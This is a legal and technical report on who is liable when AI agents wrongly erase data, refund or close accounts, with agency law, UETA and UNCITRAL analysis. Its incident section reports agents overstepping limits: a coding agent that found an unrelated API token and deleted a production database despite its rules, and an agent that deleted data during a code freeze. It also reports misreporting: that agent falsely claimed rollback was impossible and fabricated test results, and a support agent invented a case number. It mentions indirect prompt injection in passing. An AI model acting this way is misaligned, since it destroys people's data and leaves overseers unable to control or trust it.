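# Who is liable when an AI agent wrongly carries out a legally required and irreversible operation

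## The operations, the parties and the ways to get it wrong

An AI agent is software built on a language model that pursues a goal by calling tools, which are functions in other programs that change records, move money or send messages. Companies have begun to give AI agents routine work that the law requires the companies to do, such as deleting a person's data, refunding the price of faulty goods or closing an account. Much of this work is hard or impossible to undo. When it goes wrong, someone bears a loss, and the rules on who must compensate them are spread across data protection, consumer law, contract, tort, product liability and agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. This report calls those people human agents to distinguish them from AI agents.

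Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority notes in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no consensus on how to define an AI agent. The Spanish data protection authority's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) defines one simply as "an artificial intelligence system that uses language models to meet a goal". The agent's tools matter most for liability, because a mistake in using them changes a database immediately, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does harm only if somebody acts on it. The model receives a customer's message together with the company's standing instructions, then produces text that names a tool and fills in the inputs, such as a customer number and an amount. A surrounding program runs this call and returns the result to the model, which produces the next call.

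IMDA lists several ways this can fail. The agent may call a tool that does not exist, call the wrong tool, or call the right tool with the wrong input. A wrong input is harder to notice because the system may delete a record without any error, even though the record belongs to someone else.

Tools for at least one of the three operations are already on the market. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes a connection that lets AI agents create refunds and cancel subscriptions, and PayPal also offers agents a refund tool. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, lists refund processing among the ordinary business uses of AI agents. These sources don't show how many companies let agents complete such operations without human review.

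### Three operations, required or voluntary

Erasing personal data means deleting the information a company holds about an identifiable person. In the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Article 17 Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* obliges a company to erase this data "without undue delay" once one of its listed grounds applies. According to the law firm CMS, the duty can arise even if the person never asks. Erasure is voluntary when a company goes beyond its duty, for instance by extending the European right to customers who live elsewhere.

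A refund returns some or all of a price already paid. Consumer law can require one, typically because the goods were faulty or the buyer cancelled an online purchase in time. A refund is voluntary when the shop gives it as a gesture of goodwill or under a promise it chose to make, such as a longer returns period. Such a promise still binds the shop once it is in the contract. The CMA therefore tells businesses to check that an agent properly handles both kinds of request, which have different time limits and amounts.

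Closing an account ends a person's access to a service. Anti-money-laundering rules in the UK and the EU can force a bank to end its relationship with a customer whose identity it cannot verify. A shop more often has to close an account because the customer has exercised a right to cancel the contract or to have the data that make up the account erased. Either one leaves no account to keep open. Closing an account for inactivity or for breaking the company's rules is usually the company's choice.

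A mandated operation is an act that the law requires the company to perform once certain conditions are met. The same act can be mandated for one customer and voluntary for another, and an AI agent has to work out which it is from what the customer wrote and what the records contain.

### What "irreversible" means

Erasure may be irreversible in the technical sense that no copy of the data exists to restore. A backup would make the data recoverable, but a company that keeps a full copy of everything it deletes has not really erased the data.

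Mistaken payments are different because they can in principle be recovered, though this can be hard in practice. Stripe's *Canceling a refund* says the merchant has only "a very short window" to cancel a refund after sending it. After that, the merchant has to ask the recipient to return the money, and the recipient may have spent it, may refuse, or may live in another country. If the amount is modest, suing will often cost more than the merchant could recover.

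Closing an account can be the easiest of these operations to reverse, which makes its harm easy to underestimate. An employee may need only a minute to restore the account but do it two weeks late. If the owner earned a living through it, restoring it does not recover the sales lost in those two weeks.

Official guidance focuses mostly on data and money. AEPD and IMDA both recommend human approval before irreversible actions, and both give permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments as examples. Neither lists account closure. Stripe likewise marks creating a refund "Human confirmation" but not cancelling a subscription, although it advises merchants to switch on approval for tool calls in general. These are only examples, and IMDA adds that a change may be hard to reverse if it sets off further obligations. Still, a company that copied the lists unchanged would not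 require human approval for closures.

Sorting work by reversibility makes sense where the work allows it. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, graded its own IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review them. The agent handles the 60% that are minor and fully reversible, such as password resets, on its own and does not touch the riskiest 10%. This sorting is harder for a retailer, because refunds and erasure requests are routine but hard to undo, and they have a legal deadline.

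### Liability on both sides

Wrongful execution means performing a legally required operation when its conditions are not met, on the wrong person, or too widely. For example, an agent executes wrongfully if it deletes a customer's whole history when she asked only to leave a mailing list. Wrongful omission means failing to perform the operation, or performing it late or in part. The CMA gives a similar example, though the duty there is contractual, in which an agent does not always apply the shop's extended returns policy and some customers entitled to a refund do not get one.

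A company can avoid the risks of most dangerous acts by not doing them. For example, no company has to let software trade shares or post on social media. But when the law requires an operation, failing to carry it out once the conditions are met is also a breach.

Let *p* be the probability, on the information available, that the conditions are met, *E* the loss from a wrongful execution and *O* the loss from a wrongful omission. The expected loss is (1 − *p*)*E* from acting and *pO* from holding back, so acting has the lower expected loss once *p* exceeds *E*/(*E* + *O*). For an optional act, *O* is close to zero and the threshold is close to 1, so it makes sense to act only when nearly certain. A legal requirement raises *O* and so lowers the threshold. If a wrong erasure causes nine times the loss of a missed one, the threshold is 90%, and a company that waits for 99% will miss required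 erasures in cases where acting had the lower expected loss. No statute fixes such a number. A company can also delay the choice by checking, which raises or lowers *p* but uses up time before the deadline.

The conflict can even arise within one company's software. IMDA describes a customer-support agent that grants refunds to settle complaints quickly and a revenue-protection agent that blocks refunds above a certain amount. Giving either agent priority reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

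### Two customers called Anna Clarke

This report uses one invented case throughout. A retailer has two customers named Anna Clarke, one in Leeds and one in Bristol. The Leeds customer returns a faulty coat and writes to the retailer's AI customer-service agent, asking it to refund her, erase her data and close her account. She is entitled to all three.

The agent searches the customer database by name and gets two records. The model's next output contains the Bristol customer's number. The agent opens that customer's latest order and prepares a refund. An employee sees the line "Refund, erase and close: Anna Clarke", compares it with the name on the message and clicks to approve. The money goes to the Bristol customer's card because the agent chose the wrong order. Nobody typed in a wrong card number, and probably nobody could have. According to Encircle, a software company whose payments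 run on Stripe, a refund can go only to the payment method used for the original charge.

The agent then erases the Bristol customer's records, including the proofs of purchase she needs for two warranties, and closes her account, which she also uses to sell handmade lamps on the retailer's marketplace. The account stays shut for two weeks in her busiest month.

Because of one wrong customer number, the retailer has made both kinds of error. It has wrongfully erased the Bristol customer's data and closed their account, and it has wrongfully failed to erase the Leeds customer's data, refund them and close their account. The refund sent to Bristol is mainly the retailer's loss, unless the Bristol customer has to repay it after spending it. The erasure may also have removed records that would help to correct the other errors.

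### Who is involved

Both women are affected persons, meaning people whose data, money or account the operation affects. The retailer is the deployer, the company or public body that uses an AI agent in its own work. The developers are the companies that make the model or the agent product. There are often two, because the vendor of a customer-service agent commonly builds on a model that another company trained. The EU's AI Act calls a developer a provider.

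| Party | In the example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Affected persons | The two Anna Clarkes | The wording of a request, and little else |
| Deployer | The retailer | Which tools the agent can call, and what checks come first |
| Approving employee | A member of the refunds team | The last look before the call runs |
| Agent vendor | The seller of the customer-service agent | How the agent looks up customers, and what the approval screen displays |
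| Model developer | The company that trained the language model | How reliably the model produces the right tool and inputs |
| Tool suppliers | The makers of the customer database and the payment service | Whether a call needs confirmation, and how long it stays cancellable |

IMDA notes that one company can hold several of these roles. For example, a retailer that builds its own agent is both deployer and developer. The GDPR separately distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how personal data are used, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The retailer is the controller, and according to AEPD, a vendor that runs the whole agent as a service is a processor.

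The table omits the agent because it cannot be liable for anything. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, an AI agent "can owe nothing", so the duty has to rest on someone else. Attribution is the legal step that treats a machine's act as the act of a person or company, and the book predicts that courts will regard the system as the deployer's instrument. The CMA, which enforces consumer law in Britain, similarly tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. The governance professionals quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) are familiar with this view but uncomfortable with it, because a deployer may struggle to keep a person watching every agent, and an agent with write access can do irreversible harm.

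The employee had the last chance to stop the error, but nothing on her screen would have let her see it. IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has usually been right, and suggests that companies track how often reviewers reject a proposed action. Approvals from reviewers who almost never reject one may provide very little protection against errors.

### The kinds of liability

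Contract liability comes from a broken promise. The retailer has a contract with each customer and another with its agent vendor, but neither Anna Clarke is likely to have one with the model developer. Contract will remain the main instrument for disputes between the businesses in the chain, according to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026). The law firm is summarising a July 2026 statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that sets out how English law applies to new technology. The statement does not bind courts. It leaves out data protection, so it is more relevant to the refund and the closure than to the erasure.

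Tort law covers wrongs that do not depend on a contract. The most common tort is negligence, which is failing to take reasonable care and so causing foreseeable harm to someone to whom the defendant owed a duty. Strict liability does not require carelessness. Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group that supported the drafting, reports the taskforce's view in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that a careless user of AI will probably be liable for foreseeable harm, and that the maker of a general-purpose model will mostly not be liable for uses it could not foresee. English courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, such as the missing lamp sales, so the Bristol customer may do better with a claim under her marketplace contract.

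Product liability makes a producer pay for harm from a defective product, even if the producer was not careless. In Britain it probably does not cover software on its own, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 applies to goods, and Whittaker reports that pure software is unlikely to count as goods. American claimants have more room to argue. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit suggests in *Agentic AI Part II* that a claimant could call an agent defective for lacking guardrails, or for not requiring human approval of high-stakes actions. On that theory, the vendor's uninformative approval screen could be the defect.

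A company pays a regulatory fine to the state. For breaches of UK consumer law, the fine can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, and the CMA says a business may also have to compensate the consumers affected. Unless the company is ordered to pay compensation, neither Anna Clarke benefits from the fine.

Recourse is the right of a party that has paid compensation to recover some or all of it from another party. If the retailer pays both women, it may try to recover the money from the agent vendor, whose product searched for customers by name alone. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) describes one route in English law, a claim for contribution from the party at fault, such as the developer. The retailer may also have a claim under the supply contract, depending on its warranties (promises about the product), its indemnities (promises to cover a loss) and any cap on the vendor's liability, as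 Pinsent Masons explained when the taskforce's statement was still a draft. Such clauses divide the loss between the businesses that signed them. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part I* observes that under American law they cannot always override statutory duties or remove the basic duties in tort owed to outsiders. The Bristol customer may therefore still sue the retailer even if it has an indemnity that covers its whole loss.

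## How AI agents make irreversible mistakes: incidents and test results

The wrong customer number in the Anna Clarke case is one of several errors an AI agent can make when carrying out a legally required operation. To erase data, pay a refund or close an account correctly, the agent must complete six steps, each with its own typical error.

| Step | Typical error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the request | Misses "and delete my details" at the end of a long complaint | Wrongful omission |
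| Verify identity | Accepts a matching name as proof | Wrongful execution on the wrong person |
| Check conditions and exceptions | Applies the wrong time limit, or overlooks a duty to keep some of the data | Either kind |
| Find every record | Searches the customer database but not the mailing-list tool | Partial erasure, which is an omission |
| Act | Repeats a refund call that seemed to fail but had gone through | Two refunds |
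| Confirm | Sends a confirmation of something that never happened | An omission that the customer doesn't notice |

Later steps usually miss an early error, as they did with the Bristol customer's number. A later step could have caught that mistake only by comparing her record with information the agent had not yet used, such as the sender's email address.

### PocketOS, April 2026

The best-documented cases of agents destroying data come from programming. They show how an agent can gain the ability to delete something important and what happens in the hours after a deletion, although no law required the data to be deleted in these cases.

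PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one those businesses relied on. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent had been doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing. When it ran into a mismatch in its login credentials, it searched for others and found an API token, a kind of password for programs, in a file unrelated to the task. It used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system did not ask for confirmation.

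PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane wrote that nobody there knew it could also delete data, and that Railway offered no way to limit a token to one kind of operation. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab answered in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the process for creating one did not make the right choice obvious. The narrower tokens he listed work in only one workspace or one project, so they would have limited which data the agent could delete, but apparently would not have stopped it from deleting data.

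The agent also had written rules against destructive commands. Crane published a text in which the model, when asked, listed the rules it had broken. The model generated this explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of what caused the action, although many people read it as a confession. The commentator Markus Brinsa (2026) points out in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the agent broke its instructions but never exceeded its access. Instructions only make an action less likely, so ruling it out requires withholding the permission. A retailer can apply this lesson only in part, because an agent that handles erasure requests needs permission to erase, whereas the PocketOS agent had no need to delete anything.

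At first Crane believed the last three months of data were gone. Railway stored the volume's backups inside the volume, and the newest backup he could find elsewhere was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

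On Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered the data. According to *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said it took about 30 minutes to restore once they were in contact. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. The deletion was therefore reversible, and most of the harm came from the 30 hours or more when nobody at PocketOS knew that. The Bristol customer similarly loses lamp sales while she waits for her account to be restored.

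Anyone who deleted the same volume through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to cancel. The agent used an older programming interface that had no such hold period. Railway has since added one to that interface.

PocketOS and the rental businesses bore the immediate loss. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and wrote that he had contacted lawyers, while Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" that the customer had given full access. None of these accounts mentions compensation. The rental businesses had not chosen Cursor or Railway, so their natural claim would be against PocketOS, which would then have to seek recourse from its suppliers.

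### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, which also hosts the apps its users build. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing, but the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

The agent could do this because it had write access to the production database while working on development. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called this "unacceptable" in a post that SFist (2025) reproduced. He offered Lemkin a refund and announced that Replit would separate the development and production databases.

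The agent then made a second error by stating that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the database, was impossible. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recounts that Lemkin tried one anyway and got the data back. A report quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery, which may well describe the same rollback, since the tool was Replit's. If Lemkin had trusted the agent, he might have abandoned recoverable data. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page also lists reports of fabricated test results and fake data, so the agent was generally a poor source on the state of the system. Lemkin mainly lost time, while Replit had to give a refund and do the engineering work.

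Work deleted by an AI agent may not be recoverable. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware, October 2026) describes how an agent with access to a production server reportedly erased months of work on a finished season, which then could not air.

### Customer-service agents

There is no well-documented case from 2026 of a customer-service agent paying a wrong refund or wrongly closing an account. *The Quiet Catastrophe*, Virtuwise's short summary of a CNBC report, mentions the nearest case, an agent that granted unauthorised refunds to obtain positive reviews, but gives no company, date or amount.

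Most customer-service failures in which the company is named are false statements. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) describes one at the toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap, which emailed a customer a price of $69.50 for 24 rolls, a typo for 48. When the customer queried the price, the company's AI agent confirmed the wrong one. The company shut the agent down.

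Mitchell's other main example is closer to a mandated operation. Daniel Fisk Bennett needed to change the name on a Facebook page to his legal name. After dozens of messages, Facebook's AI support agent told him that it was passing the request to a person and gave him a case number. It had invented the number, and no case existed. If Bennett had been asking Facebook to erase his data, the legal deadline would have been running while no one was handling his request.

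The lack of documented wrong refunds is weak evidence that they are rare, because they are much easier to keep quiet than the deletion of a company's entire database. The amounts are usually small, and the company holds the logs. A customer who receives money by mistake has little reason to report it, and one who receives nothing may never learn that software handled the request.

### Tests under a written company policy

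Researchers can use controlled tests to count errors that never become public. The best-known test for customer service is *τ-bench* (2024). It gives an agent a written company policy, a database and a set of tools, while a second language model plays the customer. The original version covers an online shop and an airline. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists returns, exchanges, cancellations and account changes among the tasks, and refund policies and change fees among the rules. According to *CAST* (2026), 7 of the agent's 15 tools in the shop change records, as do 6 of 13 in the airline.

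There are 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. Each task's instructions allow only one correct outcome under the policy (*MUA-RL*, 2025). The score depends on how closely the agent's actions match a reference solution and whether the agent meets the customer's goal. The customer's wording and the agent's replies vary between runs (*How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy*, 2025), so an agent may pass a task once and fail it the next time.

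For this reason τ-bench uses a measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all *k* separate attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, the estimate for that task is C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The final score is the average over all tasks. An agent that passes a task in 6 of 8 runs scores 75% for one attempt but 15/28, or about 54%, for two.

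In the first results, from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 score in the shop, which measures how often it succeeds in all eight runs of a task, was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard and the runs independent, a 61% success rate would have produced eight successes in a row only about 2% of the time (0.61^8 ≈ 0.019). The actual figure was much higher because GPT-4o solved some tasks almost every time and repeatedly failed others. A company can find such repeated failures by testing, but customers who make the same kind of request may all get the same wrong result, and the company will find it harder to argue that the hundredth such mistake was unforeseeable.

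*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) later independently tested 14 models on the 50 airline tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 completed 54%, GPT-5 at its medium setting 30% and DeepSeek R1 10%. All 14 models ran in the same general-purpose agent program, and they might have done better in one written for airline bookings. These scores are more than a year old, and the models on sale in late 2026 are far stronger, so a retailer can't use either set of results to predict how often its current agent will fail.

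Newer versions of the test make the simulated customer more realistic. τ²-bench adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer also operates tools, as people do when support staff ask them to change a setting. τ-trait has 218 tasks, adds telecom and telehealth, and gives the customers different personalities.

The main weakness of these tests for assessing liability is that they score each task only as a success or a failure. An agent that refunds the wrong customer scores zero, as does one that refunds nobody. The two errors cause different losses, *E* and *O* in the earlier formula, so a retailer can't calculate its expected loss without knowing how often each occurs.

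### Tests of irreversible actions

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes how agent safety tests grew from two pioneering benchmarks in 2023 to a large, fragmented collection by early 2026. This fragmentation makes it hard to compare agents' safety scores.

Two papers from autumn 2026 come closer to the problem of legally required operations. *DelegationBench* (2026) measures when agents should ask before acting. Ideally, a retailer's agent would ask only some of the time, because asking about every refund uses up staff time and may miss deadlines. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) is about models that judge an action unsafe but still take it when working as agents. PocketOS may be an example, since the model could recite the rule against destructive commands after breaking it. If this is common, a company gains little by asking a model whether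 an erasure is safe and then leaving the same model free to carry it out.

### From a test score to 100,000 requests

Suppose a retailer's agent handles 100,000 requests a year and gets 1% of them wrong, for an expected 1,000 mistakes. If three in ten of these are wrongful executions, the agent will wrongly pay, erase or close something 300 times and fail to do what the law requires 700 times. Both rates are invented, and the fair comparison is with the retailer's staff, who also make mistakes. For example, the Scottish charity Birthlink destroyed irreplaceable records without using AI.

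The yearly total can vary widely around the average. If the mistakes were independent, it would nearly always fall between about 940 and 1,060. If they come from the agent misapplying a single rule, a change to the returns policy or an update to the model may take the total from almost none in one year to several thousand in the next.

Tests of this size also can't show that an error rate is as low as 1%. An agent that passed all 115 shop tasks, one run each, could still have a true error rate of up to about 2.6% at the 95% confidence level, or 2,600 mistakes in 100,000 requests. A tester would need about 3,000 tasks without a failure to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

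Even that assumes that real requests resemble the test. Many are easier, such as returning a single item, whereas τ-bench tasks require long conversations and several tool calls. Other differences make real work harder. The simulated shop has only 500 users and 1,000 orders, so customers are much less likely to share a name than in a large retailer's database, and a real customer's data are often spread over several systems. Real requests may be ambiguous, and the conditions for erasure come from legislation with exceptions as well as from company policy. Some customers also lie. Others may send a document containing hidden instructions to the agent, an attack called indirect prompt injection. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis* treats this attack as a greater danger for agents because they can act on the instructions immediately.

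A retailer would learn more from checking a random sample of its own agent's work. It should sample incoming messages as well as completed refunds, erasures and closures, because a request that the agent never recognised won't appear among those.

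## Whose act it is: agency law and electronic-agent statutes

A customer who sues over a wrongful refund, erasure or closure has to connect the mistake to someone the law can hold liable. When a person makes the mistake, agency law usually provides that connection by determining when a company is responsible for what someone else did on its behalf. Agency law fits software badly, so legislatures have written separate rules for contracts that machines make. Neither set of rules was written with irreversible, legally required operations in mind.

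### How the law treats a human agent

Suppose a clerk, rather than an AI agent, had read the Leeds customer's message and opened the Bristol customer's record. The clerk is a human agent, and the retailer is the principal, the person for whom a human agent acts. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, calls the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* the most authoritative text on agency law. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, published it in 2006 as an orderly statement of the case law. It isn't a statute, but American courts often follow it, and English law is similar on most of the points below. The *Restatement* says that agency arises when two persons agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control.

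Actual authority covers whatever the clerk reasonably believes the retailer wants done, based on what the retailer has told the clerk. A clerk instructed to refund customers who return faulty goods has actual authority to pay the Leeds customer. It is arguable whether that authority extends to paying the Bristol customer by mistake, since the clerk's belief is hard to call reasonable when there are two Anna Clarkes on the screen.

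Apparent authority protects outsiders from limits on an agent's authority that they couldn't have known about. If the retailer's own conduct leads a customer to reasonably believe that the clerk may act for it, the clerk's promise binds the retailer. A customer who receives an email from the refunds team promising her £80 can normally hold the retailer to it, even if an internal rule capped the clerk's refunds at £50. She couldn't enforce an offer of £10,000 for a returned coat, because no reasonable person would believe the clerk had authority to make it.

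If a manager learns that the clerk closed an account without permission and decides to leave it closed, the manager ratifies the closure, and the law treats it as authorised from the start. Ratification requires the manager to know the important facts, so signing a monthly list of closures would not normally ratify a mistake that the list doesn't reveal. Companies do something similar with software. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions a chief executive who honoured the wrong prices that the company's AI tools had quoted to customers.

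These three doctrines mostly settle whether a promise or a payment binds the company. Vicarious liability deals with harm. It makes an employer pay for torts that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer took every care in hiring, training and supervision. The claimant still has to prove that the employee committed a tort.

The employee is also personally liable. A customer can sue a careless clerk directly, and the employer can in principle recover from the clerk what it had to pay. Few do, since clerks rarely have much money. But the clerk could also lose their job, which gives them a reason to check which Anna Clarke wrote in.

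### Where software does not fit

Under a comment in the Restatement, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, because only persons can be either, and "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user foresaw, the user is in the same legal position as the user of any other faulty tool. The comment describes this as the position "at present", which leaves room for a later change.

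Agency law is hard to apply to an AI agent, which cannot consent to a legal relationship, has no assets to pay a judgment, and owes no duty of care or loyalty that it could breach. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believed, and courts have no settled way of determining that for a language model. The PocketOS agent's technical permissions were much wider than its instructions, so a court applying agency law would ask whether the deletion was within its authority. If the program is only a tool, that question would not arise, and the deletion would be the act of whoever was using the program.

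Replacing a clerk with an AI agent weakens vicarious liability the most. An AI agent can't be negligent in law, so it commits no tort for which the retailer could be vicariously liable. A customer who sues in negligence has to show that the retailer itself was careless, perhaps because it let the agent look up customers by name alone. If the retailer bought a reputable product and tested it thoroughly, the claim may fail, even though a claim over the same mistake by a clerk would have succeeded. The customer doesn't face this problem in contract, because a company that fails to do what it promised is generally in breach whether a person or a program made the mistake.

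### The American statutes

A contract requires agreement, but when one company's computer orders parts from another's, nobody agrees to anything at that moment. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute for the American states, removed this obstacle to automated contracts. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it.

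UETA defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses independently to start an action or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual". An AI agent easily fits this definition, which depends on the absence of human review and not on how the program produces its output. Despite the name, the drafters described an electronic agent in their official comments as a tool, and explained that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results because the tool has no will of its own. They had in mind order-processing software, which does only what its programming allows. They also foresaw that artificial intelligence might one day let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they expected courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

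Section 9 attributes an electronic record or signature to the person whose act it was. The drafters' comment explains that a person's acts include those of an electronic agent, such as a computer that issues a purchase order when stock runs low. The order therefore cannot be attributed to the machine. Its legal effect depends on the circumstances and on any agreement between the parties.

Section 14, as worded in the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*, lets two electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". An electronic agent can also form one with an individual, such as a shopper who clicks a button knowing that the click will complete the order. The drafters reasoned that the human intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. If an AI agent offers a customer an extra £20 to keep a scratched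 table and she accepts, the retailer can't escape the bargain merely because no employee saw it. Ordinary contract law determines the terms, and the retailer can still plead mistake.

Section 10 protects individuals from their own mistakes. Suppose a customer with two orders means to cancel one but types the number of the other, and the retailer's agent immediately cancels the wrong order. She can avoid the effect of her message if the agent "did not provide an opportunity for the prevention or correction of the error". She must also report the mistake promptly, return anything she received because of it, and not have benefited from it. The retailer cannot remove this right by contract, but it can prevent the problem by having the agent show her the order and ask her to confirm. British regulations of 2002 similarly require online sellers to let consumers find and correct input errors before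 ordering.

The protection does not cover errors made by the electronic agent, which UETA mostly leaves to the general law of mistake. The remedy also assumes that the parties can go back to where they started. A customer who typed "delete my account history" when she meant her search history may be able to avoid the message's legal effect, but that will not restore her order records.

The federal Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000 (E-SIGN) applies to interstate and foreign commerce, so it matters in New York too. It prevents a court from refusing effect to a contract or record solely because an electronic agent took part, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN contains no test for attribution, so a court has to look to other law, usually the state's version of section 9, and then to the idea that a tool's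 output is attributable to its user. The Restatement rests on the same idea, so the statutes confirm the common law more than they change it.

### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts model statutes that countries can adopt. Its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, published with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025), covers systems that are "capable of carrying out actions" without human review, including systems whose output is not predetermined. Because the test is what the system can do, the Model Law still covers an AI agent when an employee approves a particular action.

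Article 7 attributes an automated action according to the procedure the parties to the contract have agreed. If they have not agreed on one, it attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The guide lists factors that may identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its operating settings and who benefited from the action. The person does not need to have known about the particular action, and a surprising outcome is not by itself a reason to deny attribution. Attribution also does not depend on who runs the servers, so a retailer that rents a customer-service agent from a vendor would normally be its user, even though the vendor operates it.

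Attribution under article 7 doesn't establish liability. UNCITRAL describes it as ordinarily a preliminary step, after which other law decides what the consequences are.

Article 8 is optional for countries that adopt the Model Law. The guide starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of what its automated system produces, and the article makes an exception for some unexpected actions. The other party to the contract cannot rely on an automated action if the business "could not reasonably have expected the action" and the other party knew, or should have known, that the business did not expect it. If an AI agent offered a customer £10,000 for a returned coat, her claim to the money would probably fail under this article, just as it would under the rules of apparent authority if a clerk had made the offer. The parties can agree on a different rule.

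Under Article 10, a party that fails to comply with a rule of law does not escape the consequences "on the sole ground that it used an automated system", unless another law provides otherwise. For example, a retailer that missed a legal deadline for paying a refund could not defend itself just by pointing to its software.

So far the Model Law has had little visible effect on national law. The UN General Assembly decided without a vote to recommend it to all states (*Model Law on Automated Contracting*, 2024). But UNCITRAL (2026) has no column for it in its 1 September 2026 overview of enactments. This suggests, but does not prove, that no state had reported adopting it by then. By contrast, UNCITRAL counts 88 states with legislation based on or influenced by its 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce.

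The newer text may spread indirectly. According to the Cambridge International Law Journal, the Commonwealth's 2025 Model Law on Digital Trade covers automated contracting. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* says the Model Law is meant to help member states adopt UNCITRAL's newer models. Mauritius's *Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026* recognises contracts formed through "automated message systems", though that term comes from a 2005 UN convention. Businesses can also write their own rules. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are preparing standard clauses for the European Law Institute, in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, but the Institute has not yet approved them.

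### Do these rules reach erasures and closures?

Legislators wrote these statutes so that companies could rely on contracts made by machines. The statutes only partly fit acts like erasing data or closing an account, because a company does these without anyone's agreement.

| Operation | UETA and E-SIGN | UNCITRAL Model Law |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | Probably covered, as performance of a sale | Covered where it performs a contract |
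| Account closure | Probably covered where it ends a contract | Covered where it ends a contract |
| Erasure | Doubtful | Mostly outside, and data protection law takes priority |

A refund is the easiest case because UETA's automated transactions include performing an existing contract as well as making a new one, and repaying the price of faulty goods is part of dealing with the sale. But UETA excludes the parts of American commercial law that deal with cheques and bank transfers, so it may determine who is treated as giving the instruction to pay, while other rules govern the movement of the money.

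It is less clear whether UETA covers account closure. UETA applies to records that relate to a transaction, which requires dealings between two or more people, and the drafters explained that purely unilateral acts, such as making a will, fall outside it. But in a comment on another section they treated notices given under a contract of sale as part of the same transaction as the sale. A message ending the Bristol customer's marketplace contract looks more like such a notice than like a will. The Model Law leaves less doubt, because article 2 lists termination among the actions it covers. Coverage means only that the retailer can't deny having closed the account, and the contract then determines whether it was entitled to.

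Erasure fits these statutes worst. The duty to erase usually comes from data protection law, and the person may have no contract with the company, for example if she once joined a mailing list. One could argue that her request and the company's reply are dealings between two persons, and that the agent's command to delete is an electronic record relating to them. Even then, section 9 would settle only whose command it was, which is a small part of the problem once the data are gone. UNCITRAL states in its guide that the Model Law is not meant to settle issues outside the contractual setting, although its principles may offer guidance there. It adds that the Model Law does not affect laws on automated processing of personal data.

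This gap matters less than it first appears, because a duty to erase data doesn't depend on anyone's intention. Contract law needed special rules for machines because a contract does depend on intention, and a machine has none. Data protection law places the duty to erase directly on the controller, which fulfils it by erasing the right person's data. A statutory duty to refund works the same way.

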